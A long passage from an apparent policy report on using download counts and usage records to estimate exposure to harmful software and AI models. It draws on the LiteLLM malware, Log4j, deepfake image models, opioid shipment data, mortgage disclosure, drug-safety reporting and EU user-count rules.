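By PyPI's figures, the infected versions of LiteLLM were downloaded 119,000 times in 152 minutes, an average of 783 downloads a minute. This was 46 per cent of LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute. PyPI attributes these downloads to users who had not pinned LiteLLM to a specific version, so the installer chose the newest one. At 783 downloads a minute, blocking the package ten minutes sooner would have prevented roughly 7,800 downloads.

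In the fourth step, an analyst should remove only requests from mirrors and security scanners, which store or inspect a package without running it. Studies of popularity filter out downloads by test systems, but an analyst should keep them here because a company's test system often holds the keys to its servers, and the malware stole keys from such machines as readily as from a person's laptop. Mirrors and scanners probably made few of the downloads. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8, and all but 421 came through the installers pip and uv, though a scanner can use pip too.

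Some real downloads did no harm, because the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of that version. Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous because its code ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Most of the 72,000 downloads that FutureSearch missed were probably of 1.82.8, because it was the newest version.

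The sixth step provides little information in this case. LiteLLM released a safe version, 1.83.0, but PyPI had already blocked the infected ones, so users could no longer choose them. Upgrading also doesn't recover a stolen key. Repairing the damage means replacing every password and key that the malware could reach, and no registry records those replacements.

### From downloads to victims

Investigators can seldom check an exposure estimate against the stolen data, but in this case the data surfaced. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 sets of data from automated build and test machines to 2,488 company domains.

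That is about 48 downloads per organisation it could identify. The real ratio may be lower, because many files contain passwords and keys but no email address, domain or server name to identify their owner.

The archive also contains more than three times as many files as there were downloads, which InfoStealers doesn't explain. One machine could have sent several files, since version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started. A company could also have downloaded the package once, stored it internally and installed that copy on many machines. The attackers had compromised other software in the same campaign, so some files may not come from LiteLLM.

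A download total is therefore not a strict maximum for the number of machines exposed. If D is the number of downloads, c the average number of machines each download reaches, and m the average number of exposed machines per organisation, counting a machine again each time it downloads the package, then the number of organisations is

N = D × c / m.

With 119,000 downloads and c = 1, the result is 11,900 organisations if m is 10 and 1,190 if m is 100. Neither c nor m appears in the download records, so an analyst has to estimate them from other evidence, such as a survey of affected companies, and should publish the resulting range.

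Exposure doesn't prove harm either. CloudSEK, another security company, linked the stolen files to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated pipelines. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) says these totals "are not a victim count". According to CPO Magazine, the figures come with a warning that they don't prove attackers compromised every listed organisation or stole every credential. An owner who replaces a stolen key before anyone uses it may suffer no further loss.

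Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. At March's ratio, that would mean about 1,000 identifiable organisations, a figure reasonable only for planning a response. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

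The October attack also shows why the list of copies must cover more than one registry. PyPI removed the infected version at 15:23 German time, but KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that infected Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, remained available until 16:20. PyPI's count omits anyone who fetched one of those images in those 57 minutes. In March the official Docker image had been safe because LiteLLM's developers had pinned the versions of the packages inside it.

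### A faulty model on the Hub

An agency tracing a model that writes insecure code would have less information. It could use a daily archive to add up downloads of the original and every known conversion since the release. But the Hub publishes one download total per repository, so if the developer replaced the faulty weights in the same repository, the total would combine downloads of the old and new weights. If the developer instead published the corrected model in a new repository and put a warning on the old page, the agency could compare the two totals.

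Hugging Face could narrow the range considerably with the daily count that includes each user only once. If u₁ to u_T are those counts for the T days of the period, the number of different users U must satisfy

max(u₁, …, u_T) ≤ U ≤ u₁ + … + u_T.

Suppose a model had 9,000 unique users on its busiest day, and its daily unique-user counts add up to 240,000. Then between 9,000 and 240,000 different users requested the model. The minimum holds because each user is counted only once a day, and the maximum would require that no user ever returned on another day. The raw public download count gives no useful minimum, since a single test system could have produced most of it. Even the daily unique-user counts would measure accounts and internet addresses rather than people.

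### Four years of Log4j downloads

The longest public record of a repair concerns Log4j, a component that Java programs use to log their activity. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that let attackers take over a program by getting it to log a specially written message. The developers released a fixed version on 10 December, but programmers could still download the old versions from Maven Central, the main public collection of Java components. The security company Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it could see which versions programmers chose.

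Sonatype built a public tracker that showed downloads of each Log4j version by the hour and the vulnerable share by country. Sonatype's *Critical Log4j Vulnerability Still Being Downloaded 40% of the Time* announced the tracker and put the vulnerable share at 40 per cent. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022) gives 41 per cent for the five weeks to 10 March 2022. Cloud Wars reported that the share was one in four a year after the disclosure. Sonatype's *Log4j Vulnerability Resource Center* still put it above 10 per cent nearly three years after the fix. The latest figure, in Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025), is 13 per cent of 299,643,258 downloads, or about 39 million.

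Most of the improvement thus came in the first year or two. The share has since levelled off, and further warnings may not change it. HEAL Security lists automated builds, poorly maintained projects and testing by researchers and attackers among the likely reasons. Downloads for testing expose nobody, but Sonatype's headline shares don't separate them from the rest.

The share also depends on which versions count as safe. In HEAL Security's figure, every version from 2.15.0 onwards counts as fixed. But researchers soon found more flaws, and Log4j's developers released three more updates that December, ending with 2.17.1. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reports that the two newest versions made up 40 per cent of downloads after 5 January 2022. By that stricter standard, about 60 per cent were still out of date.

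The share of downloads that are vulnerable can differ greatly from the share of companies that are. Suppose nine companies have upgraded and download Log4j ten times a month each, while a tenth has an old script that downloads the vulnerable version every hour. In a 30-day month, the tenth company makes 720 of the 810 downloads, so 89 per cent of downloads are vulnerable but only 10 per cent of companies are. Downloads can also understate the problem, because a company that installed Log4j in 2020 and never rebuilt its software adds none. Cloud Wars cites Tenable research that found 72 per cent of organisations still vulnerable at about the time when only a quarter of downloads were. One forgotten server may be enough for an organisation to be counted in Tenable's figure.

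Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* reports that 29 per cent of downloads in India and 28 per cent in China were vulnerable in 2025, compared with 9 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in France. A few large automated systems could account for part of a country's figure, but the differences would still help a national agency decide whether to repeat its warnings. Hugging Face could publish similar figures by country for a faulty model.

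The US government's main inquiry into Log4j seems to have made little or no use of Maven Central's download records. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) draws on interviews with and information requests to nearly 80 organisations and individuals, but its account of the events and its findings do not cite these records. It is unclear whether another official body relied on them.

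On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, threatened legal action against companies that failed to deal with the flaw. The Board mentions anecdotal reports that the threat prompted many companies to act, but leaves the question open. Sonatype saw companies upgrading from 5 January, but linked this to their return from the holidays. Comparing American download figures with those of countries that had the same holidays but no such threat would have helped to separate the two explanations.

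The Board's findings also show that widespread exposure doesn't always lead to equally widespread harm. It learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure and concluded that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted, although about four in ten downloads were still of vulnerable versions that March. The Board was cautious about this conclusion because many organisations didn't record or report attacks. It also expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer, and downloads in 2025 are consistent with that.

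### Image models made to imitate real people

Some releases can't be repaired because they are made to cause harm. In the Oxford Internet Institute study *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the supply of image models made to depict particular people without their consent. They began by using the API of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity".

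The study found 34,439 models, which were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of 433 each. Four in five were adapters. Many uploaders reported training an adapter on as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training takes 15 minutes. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women. Some subjects weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

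The total excludes models whose uploaders left off the tag and any that Civitai had removed before the search. Hawkins and colleagues also searched Civitai and Hugging Face by name for variants of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, to find out whether people were adapting popular models for this purpose. After dropping rarely used models, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 and found about 2,080 that imitated real people. About 96 per cent of these depicted women.

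| Models imitating real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 11 | 799 |
| Flux variants | 186 | 1,085 |
| Downloads of the Flux variants | 75,632 in a month | 721,705 in total |

The download counts in the last row cover different periods. Civitai's total is nearly ten times Hugging Face's, but it had built up over about five months, since Flux came out in August 2024, while Hugging Face's figure covers one month. Civitai averaged roughly 144,000 downloads a month, about twice Hugging Face's figure. This comparison is also approximate, because the platforms may count downloads differently.

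Download counts are a particularly poor guide to the number of victims here, because the victims are the people depicted, not the downloaders. One user can make thousands of images from a single download, and a model shared among a dozen classmates can do serious harm without appearing in any ranking. The number of people depicted would be a better starting point for estimating victims, but download counts could still help a platform decide which models to review first.

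Analysts can use the same method to count downloads of models whose safety training has been removed, but a search by name or tag finds only those whose names or tags indicate the removal.

Hugging Face's rules banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet the study found nearly 200 such models there. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 5,000 former Civitai models that users had re-uploaded.

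### What continues after removal

When a host removes a model, its download counter stops, but the copies people have already downloaded still work. Re-uploaded copies start new counters at zero. For example, a model might have 50,000 downloads before its removal, and three re-uploads might then get 4,000, 2,500 and 500. Each re-upload looks minor on its own page, although people have downloaded the same weights 57,000 times in total. An analyst who saved the original's hash before the removal can find identical copies, but not converted ones.

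A model can remain widely downloaded after its publisher withdraws it, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Runway, the company that had published it on the Hub, deleted it in August 2024, and other users uploaded it again under a different account. A few months later, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads a month. Anyone tracking only Runway's repository would have seen the downloads stop.

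Withdrawn datasets also continue to circulate. In 2019, after criticism over privacy, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, both collections of images of people. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers kept using both through copies and derived datasets. It traced this use through published papers, a method that doesn't need the host's records but finds only users who publish.

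### Whether counts advertise harmful models

Publishing a harmful model's download count could help people find it. Someone looking for a model that imitates a particular actress can take a high count as a sign that it works well. Shen and Sood's experiment with fake downloads offers only limited reassurance, because it tested small increases in the download counts of ordinary software.

Publishing download totals shows the scale of a problem that a platform might otherwise dismiss. A platform would find it hard to describe almost 15 million downloads as a few isolated uploads. Showing that scale requires only a total for the whole category, not a list of models. Hawkins and colleagues mostly report totals by platform, gender and occupation, though they also name three of the actresses depicted. A researcher can send model names privately to the host, which needs them to act. Withholding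 the names matters even after the models are removed, because people can search for re-uploaded copies by name.

More openness is justified for vulnerable software. Attackers already knew about Log4Shell, so they learned little from Sonatype's tracker, while users had a reason to check their own systems. Publishing lists of exposed organisations is riskier. After the March attack on LiteLLM, CloudSEK published a searchable table with each organisation's name and number of exposed secrets. The table could also show criminals where to look for keys that nobody has replaced. Hudson Rock lets companies look up their domains but shows the stolen data only to those that complete a disclosure process. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) points out that neither approach reaches owners whom the files don't identify.

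Users can sort models by downloads on the model platforms, so a high count can lead more people to a model. A host that receives a credible report about a model could immediately remove it from the rankings and keep recording its downloads while staff investigate. The count would then remain available as evidence without attracting more users.

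## How regulators in other fields use transaction and usage records

Regulators were using records of purchases, loans and users long before anyone shared AI models. Some of those records are far more detailed than download counts. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has records of which company sold which pills to which pharmacy on which day, yet it did little with them while opioid deaths rose. The European Commission has imposed heavy legal duties on large companies using little more than user totals the companies reported themselves.

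### Painkiller shipments

The DEA keeps its shipment records in a database called the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). US law requires manufacturers and distributors of the most tightly controlled drugs to report their transactions to it. About 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

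An ARCOS record contains the names, addresses and registration numbers of the seller and the buyer, along with the drug, the date, the number of doses and the weight. This description comes from *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019), the Sixth Circuit ruling that opened the database to the press. ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy or hospital, so it holds no information about patients.

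For years the public could see only quarterly totals by weight for areas that share the first three digits of a postal code, and could not identify individual pharmacies from them. Then, in 2016, West Virginia's attorney general gave the newspaper company HD Media figures for every retail pharmacy in the state. Its reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and prompted a committee of the House of Representatives to investigate. The committee's report singled out a pharmacy in a town of 406 people that had received nearly 13 million doses of the opioids hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2006 and 2012, or about 12 doses a day for every resident.

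About 1,300 cities, counties and tribes were suing drug companies over the cost of the opioid epidemic. A federal judge in Ohio ordered the DEA to give the plaintiffs its national records for 2006 to 2014, on condition that they keep the records confidential. The plaintiffs used the records to add companies they hadn't known about and drop others they had sued by mistake. HD Media and The Washington Post asked three of the counties for copies under state public-records laws. The DEA objected that publication would harm investigations, the companies objected that it would help their competitors, and the judge refused the request.

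In June 2019 the Sixth Circuit overturned that decision, with one of its three judges partly dissenting. The majority noted that the records were at least four years old, that they were ordinary business records the companies had submitted themselves, and that neither the DEA nor the companies could point to any harm from the West Virginia release. The DEA could still ask to withhold particular records tied to an ongoing investigation, but the lower-court judge could not impose another blanket ban.

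The Washington Post's first story from the data, which the Sun Journal also carried, reported that six companies distributed three-quarters of the 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped from 2006 to 2012. CNN (2019) gave figures for individual companies.

| Company | Role | Pills, 2006–2012 | Share of 76 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGx | Manufacturer | 28.9 billion | 38% |
| Actavis Pharma | Manufacturer | 26.5 billion | 35% |
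| Purdue Pharma | Manufacturer | 2.5 billion | 3% |
| McKesson | Distributor | 14.1 billion | 19% |
| Walgreens | Distributor | 12.6 billion | 17% |
| Cardinal Health | Distributor | 10.7 billion | 14% |

CBS News reported that the vast majority of the pills were generics, although Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, was the company most people blamed. It also reported that shipments sped up even after Purdue paid a $635 million fine for misleading marketing. A second data release brought the total for 2006 to 2014 to more than 100 billion pills, according to KFF Health News' *What Does An Opioid Crisis Look Like?* (2020).

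Purdue's 3 per cent is a share of the number of pills. A 30-milligram tablet counts the same as a 5-milligram one, although it contains six times as much of the drug. OxyContin tablets were known for their high dose, so Purdue's share by weight would probably be larger. Anyone with the ARCOS records can calculate it, since each record includes both the number of doses and the grams.

### Why the DEA had not acted

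The DEA had all of this data before the newspapers did. It also knew that supply was growing, because it sets the yearly limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. Its oxycodone limit for 2013 was more than four times the limit for 2002, and it made no large cut until 2017. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), the source of these figures, concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond.

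Some of the problems were in the data. Because some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, DEA analysts waited for a full year of data before listing suspicious buyers. A problem that began in 2018 would not appear on a list until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had detected in 949 fatal overdoses.

A separate rule required companies to report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. The DEA's central database held reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 companies. Most of the others sent theirs to local DEA offices, and when the inspectors asked for those reports, the DEA couldn't find them.

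But better data alone would probably not have solved the problem. As GAO describes it, the DEA's ARCOS team mostly answered questions from investigators. It received 800 requests in 2018, about 60 per cent of them for background checks, which investigators used mainly in scheduled inspections. Every three months, the team ran one automated comparison of an area's drug purchases with its population. It had no program that continually searched for unusual patterns, such as a pharmacy buying far more than its neighbours. DEA officials said they needed more staff for that.

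Most of the industry representatives who discussed instant reporting with GAO thought it would add little, because "trends don't happen in a day". They had an interest in avoiding new duties, but the West Virginia case supports their view, since anyone who checked year-old figures would still notice a pharmacy that had received 13 million doses over seven years.

From 2013 the DEA also rarely issued immediate suspension orders, its strongest tool against a pharmacy or distributor. Its investigators and lawyers worked together so badly that local offices became reluctant to propose them. An agency that archives model downloads could repeat the DEA's failure if it consults the archive only after someone else reports a problem.

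### Mortgage applications

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to publish data on their mortgage lending. At first they disclosed only how many loans they had made in each area, which was of little use for judging a bank. Amendments in 1989 required them to report each applicant's race, sex and income, and to include refused applications as well as approved ones.

The public can now download the mortgage records loan by loan, with some details altered to protect borrowers' privacy. Before a 2015 rule put them all on one website, people had to request each lender's loan-level file from that lender. Orrick's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026) reports that records for 2025 from about 4,768 lenders came out on 31 March 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau exempts institutions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting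 the data in 2026.

The first records on individual mortgage applicants, published in October 1991, caused an outcry. Lenders had refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. In Boston, they had refused high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. The lenders replied that the data lacked credit histories, debts and the size of each loan relative to the property's value, and that these factors explained the difference in refusal rates.

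An invented case shows why the objection deserved an answer. Suppose a bank ignores race and refuses 10 per cent of applicants with good credit and 40 per cent of those with poor credit. If 10 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of minority applicants have poor credit, the refusal rates are

White applicants: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

Minority applicants: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

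A bank can refuse minority applicants almost twice as often as other applicants even if it treats everyone with the same credit alike. If the published data omits credit histories, regulators can't use it to distinguish this bank from one that discriminates.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston set out to collect the missing information. They asked local lenders which applicant characteristics they considered, then requested those details for every Black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional mortgage in 1990 and for a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. They published the results in two versions.

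| | 1992 working paper | 1996 article |
|---|---|---|
| Difference before adjustment | 2.7 refusals of minority applicants for each white one, at equal numbers | 18 percentage points |
| Difference after adjustment | About 1.6 to 1 | Just over 8 percentage points |
| Comparison | Minority applicants with white applicants' characteristics: 17%, against 11% for white applicants | White applicants with minority applicants' characteristics: 20%, against 28% for minority applicants |

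The 1992 figures come from *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), and the later ones from a Boston Fed summary (2020). The two sets look inconsistent because one assigns minority applicants the finances of white applicants, while the other assigns white applicants the finances of minority applicants. Both show that lenders were right that the missing information mattered but wrong that it explained everything.

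The 1992 paper also explains how discrimination could go unnoticed in inspections. Minority applicants with flawless records were almost certain to be approved, but fewer than one borrower in five had a flawless record, and lenders overlooked flaws more readily in white applicants. Nearly every refusal therefore had a plausible reason on file. An examiner visiting a single bank with few minority applicants would find only the worst abuses, because the pattern appears only when many banks' decisions are combined.

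The study led many lenders to review their practices and supervisors to change how they examined banks, according to *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, a later reply to its critics. Other economists kept objecting that the study might have left out a relevant characteristic, and newer research gives that objection more weight. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data that includes credit scores. Applicants' finances explained most of the racial differences in refusals, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. Risks that the researchers couldn't observe directly explained at least part of that gap.

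An investigation carried by News 12 used public data and found instead that lenders were 80 per cent more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white ones. The two results use different units. If lenders refuse 5 per cent of white applicants, for example, "80 per cent more" means 9 per cent, a gap of four percentage points. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from credit scores. Lenders now report these to the government, but the public files still omit them. Researchers with access to the confidential files can use them, as *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022) does. The public can now see debts and loan-to-value ratios, so two of the lenders' three main objections from 1991 no longer apply.

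Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, accepted that the published data alone could not settle the role of race. But the data showed a difference too large to ignore, which gave the Boston Fed a reason to ask for more data. A regulator could treat download counts the same way. It could ask Hugging Face for detailed request records on a random sample of a few hundred models, measure how much of their traffic comes from test systems, and use the result to interpret the public counts for the rest.

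### Side effects and prescriptions

Medicine regulators use prescription data to interpret reports of side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of suspected side effects from manufacturers, which must pass on the ones they learn of, and from doctors and patients, who report voluntarily. Each report describes a patient, the drugs taken, the reaction and its outcome, and the public can search a version without names. A widely used drug can collect more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer, so FDA reviewers also look at estimates of how many prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed. The agency buys these estimates from commercial data companies such as IQVIA.

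Here are two invented drugs for the same condition.

| In one year | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of liver injury | 300 | 60 |
| Prescriptions dispensed | 20 million | 1 million |
| Reports per million prescriptions | 15 | 60 |

Drug B has four times as many reports per prescription as Drug A, even though Drug A has five times as many reports in total. The number of prescriptions is the denominator, which measures how much each drug is used.

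The choice of denominator changes the answer. Drug B's rate per prescription is four times Drug A's, but if a prescription lasts 90 days for Drug A and 30 days for Drug B, Drug B's rate per day of use is 12 times as high.

Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in August 2001, after deaths from a severe breakdown of muscle tissue. The following year, three FDA staff members, Staffa, Chang and Green, compared it with similar drugs in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Cerivastatin had 31 fatal reports from about 9.8 million prescriptions, or 3.16 per million. The older drug lovastatin had 19 from about 99 million, or 0.19 per million. Cerivastatin had less than twice as many fatal reports as lovastatin, but its rate per prescription was more than 16 times as high.

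A difference that large is hard to explain away, but smaller ones often mean little because nobody knows what fraction of reactions people report. Suppose doctors report 10 per cent of the liver injuries from Drug A, which they have known for years, and 40 per cent of those from Drug B, which has been in the news. The true numbers of injuries are then 3,000 and 150, and both drugs cause 150 injuries per million prescriptions. The FDA's 2005 guidance to companies therefore advises extreme caution in comparing reporting rates and warns against treating them as the true frequency of a side effect.

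Reports also work badly for illnesses that are already common. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack may not suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because a clinical trial had found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA has since built a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance and medical records. These contain both the prescription and any later illness, so the agency no longer has to combine numbers from two sources to estimate how often a drug's users fall ill.

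Researchers who count AI incidents face the same problem. Dividing incidents by raw downloads would make models that developers test heavily look safe, and make a model that serves millions of customers from one downloaded copy look extremely dangerous. Suppose one model has 40 reported incidents and 20 million downloads, and another has 10 incidents and one million downloads. The first appears five times safer, with two incidents per million downloads against ten. But if test systems made 95 per cent of the first model's downloads and none of the second's, excluding them raises the first model's rate to 40 per million, four times the second's.

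### User counts under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. If the number reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate the service as "very large", which makes it subject to the Act's strictest rules. The service must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

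Companies publish only one figure per service, and the law leaves them some freedom in calculating it. They should count each person once where they can, even if that person uses both an app and a website. They may exclude bots if they can do so without extra tracking. The Commission can ask how a company reached its figure and can also rely on other information. To lose the designation, a service has to stay below the threshold for a full year, as the video site Stripchat did before the Commission ended its designation in 2025.

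Several companies went to the EU's General Court over the rules, and three rulings from 2025 bear on how to count.

The fashion retailer Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users, but it argued that only about 30 million should count under the Digital Services Act. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act. It based the lower figure on the value of the other sellers' sales. The court ruled against Zalando in September. Although the company held the detailed records, it could not show which visitors had seen other sellers' goods, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

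Meta and TikTok won their case the same month on procedural grounds. Large services pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee based partly on their user numbers. The Commission had laid down its method of counting users in the individual decisions that set the fees. The court held that a method this important belonged in general legislation, and gave the Commission up to a year to replace the decisions.

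Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that a shop doesn't pose the risks the Act is meant to address. In November the court rejected this too, holding that lawmakers could reasonably treat services with more than 45 million users as a risk to society, for instance because they can expose so many people to illegal products.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that category. The Commission announced this in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Creatives Unite's *Commission: ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Are Very Large Online Services* gives the user numbers each company had reported.

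| Service | Monthly EU users | Above the threshold by |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million | 254% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 27% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 3.6% |

A slightly different rule for removing bots or duplicate accounts might have changed the outcome for Roblox, whereas no plausible counting error would have changed it for ChatGPT. The unexplained fall in Qwen3.5-4B's all-time downloads in June 2026 was 8.6 per cent, more than twice Roblox's margin.

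The Commission was slow to designate ChatGPT even though its user count was clear. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced about 120 million users in October 2025 and that the Commission hoped to decide by the end of March 2026. The decision came five months later than that. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the new duties apply only from January 2027, about 15 months after OpenAI's announcement.

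Much of the difficulty was legal. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites, and lawmakers wrote that definition before ChatGPT existed. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission settled on calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The 159.1 million figure also covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this is only part of ChatGPT's use.

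### A counting standard from libraries

University libraries want to know how often readers use the online journals they pay for. In the early 2000s each publisher counted use in its own way, so libraries couldn't compare one subscription with another. Libraries and publishers therefore created COUNTER, a shared code of practice that sets rules for counting. If a reader clicks on the same article twice within 30 seconds, the publisher counts one request. Publishers must exclude activity by robots, which they identify using a common public list, and must report large-scale automated analysis of texts separately from ordinary reading. Independent auditors test whether a publisher's reports follow the rules.

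COUNTER also has a stricter measure that counts each article once per session. If the publisher has no better way to identify a session, it treats all requests from one internet address and browser within the same clock hour as one session.

The imaginary test system loads a model 500 times a day, or about once every three minutes. The 30-second rule would remove none of these downloads, leaving 15,000 in 30 days. The session rule would count at most one an hour, or 720 in 30 days. If the system identified itself as a robot on the list, the count would be zero. None of these counts is obviously correct for AI models, but readers who knew that every host used the same rule could at least compare the hosts' counts.

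Publishers follow COUNTER because libraries ask for its figures when deciding which subscriptions to renew, though no law requires it. Model hosts have no comparable customers, since most people download models for free. Governments and research funders could create some of that pressure by accepting only audited counts as evidence of a model's popularity.

### What made the records usable

Five conditions helped regulators use these records: a legal duty to report, common definitions, identifiable parties, independent checks and a body able to act. No field fully met all five, and AI download records meet fewer of them than the records in any of those fields.

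| Condition | Painkillers | Mortgages | Medicine safety | EU user counts | AI downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes, except for small lenders | For manufacturers' reports, not for prescription data | Yes | None to publish counts per model |
| Common definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes for reports, but reporting habits vary | Loose | One host's rules, which vary by library |
| Identifiable parties | Seller and buyer | Lender | Manufacturer | Company | Uploader |
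| Independent check | Trading partners' reports | Bank examiners | Company inspections | Mostly after designation | None published |
| Body able to act | DEA | Bank supervisors | FDA | European Commission | Depends on the use |

Hugging Face publishes its download counts by choice and could change or stop publishing them at any time. The Digital Services Act wouldn't prevent this, because it requires a user total for a whole service, not for each model. A legal duty to publish the counts could start small, as mortgage disclosure did. The first mortgage disclosures contained so little detail that they hardly helped anyone, and Congress took 14 years to improve them, but by then lenders already had to report.

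**Common definitions.** Mortgage lenders all use the same definition of a refusal, but a download can mean different things for two models on the same site. A shared definition is probably the easiest condition to meet, because Hugging Face and rivals such as ModelScope could agree on a counting code like COUNTER without waiting for a law. They could publish the new count beside the old one.

**Identifiable parties.** ARCOS identifies buyers because everyone who handles controlled drugs commercially must register with the DEA. Few people would accept such a register for downloading AI models, most of which are harmless. Regulators can often do without one. The public mortgage files don't name applicants, and the Commission doesn't know who uses Reddit. For AI models, daily user totals by country would be enough for most purposes.

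The opioid case offers a model for sharing the request log when an agency needs it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the DEA let state attorneys general see ARCOS data on condition that it received a list of who had the data, a signed confidentiality form from each of them, and notice of any request to make the data public. Hugging Face could set the same conditions. The Sixth Circuit also gave weight to the age of the records, which suggests that Hugging Face could publish more detailed download data after a few years, when the data no longer reveals much about anyone's current business.

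The DEA can check one company's reported sales against another's reported purchases. Downloads have no second record because the people who download models don't report anything, so an auditor would have to recount a sample of requests from Hugging Face's log. This audit should happen before anyone relies on the download count. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a service has to pay for audits only after its own user count has led to it being designated as very large.

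Whether a body is able to act on the records is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because the DEA appeared to meet it. The DEA had the records, the power to suspend companies and a clear mission, but it missed a pharmacy with enough pills for a city. Sonatype's figures on vulnerable Log4j downloads may have lacked such a body altogether, since they were public for years and no official body clearly relied on them. The Digital Services Act handles this better by setting a threshold in law, so that a company and the Commission both know what should happen when a count passes it. An agency that monitors model downloads could set a similar rule on a smaller scale. For example, whenever a model with a known serious flaw gains 10,000 downloads in a week, a named official would have to contact the host within two days and record the reply.

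## Using download figures in AI law and policy

Under one rule in the EU's AI Act, the spread of a model can lead directly to legal duties. The Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models, those able to do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group when its training used more than a set amount of computation. The European Commission can also designate individual models after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, two of which concern users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users.

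Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about the model's market impact, but the AI Act's *Recital 111* calls for designation to be based on an overall assessment of the criteria. A developer can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

It is also unclear whether a popular model of modest ability could qualify. Under Recital 111, either exceptional capabilities or a significant market impact due to reach is enough. But Article 3, which contains the Act's binding definitions, describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A developer could argue that this definition excludes a small, widely used model.

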